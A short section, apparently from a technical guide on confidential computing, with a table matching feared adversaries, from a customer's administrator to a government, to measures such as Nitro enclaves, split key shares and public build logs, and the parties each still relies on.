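### Choosing measures by adversary

The table assumes that the relying party already checks attestation documents correctly.

| Feared adversary | Most useful measure | Who or what still needs trust |
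|---|---|---|
| The customer's administrator | A Nitro enclave, or an attested instance if the model needs a GPU | AWS and the measured software |
| Someone who can change a KMS key policy | A key server outside AWS | Amazon's root, the hypervisor and the server's administrators |
| One dishonest or hacked key server | Shares of the key on several independent servers | Enough of the servers, and the machine that uses the key |
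| A rogue AWS employee | An outside key server that limits and records releases | AWS's internal controls |
| AWS as a company, when the secret is a short key | Shares in enclaves of different operators, combined on the user's own device | At least one of the operators if all shares are necessary, and the shared software |
| AWS as a company, when the secret is a model | Another host with full chip-vendor measurements, or the owner's own machines | The new host's physical conduct and the chip vendor, or the owner's own staff |
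| A service operator who may run the machine in its own laboratory | Proof of Cloud, with a list of the provider's processors | The cloud provider and Intel |
| A software company that may give one user a special build | A public log of reproducible builds | Whoever reviews the logged builds |
| A dishonest chip vendor | Evidence that also needs the cloud operator's signature | The cloud operator, and the absence of a backdoor in the processor |
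| A government with power over several of the companies | For a key, holders in different countries. For a model, the owner's own machines outside that government's reach | At least one holder, or the owner's physical security |
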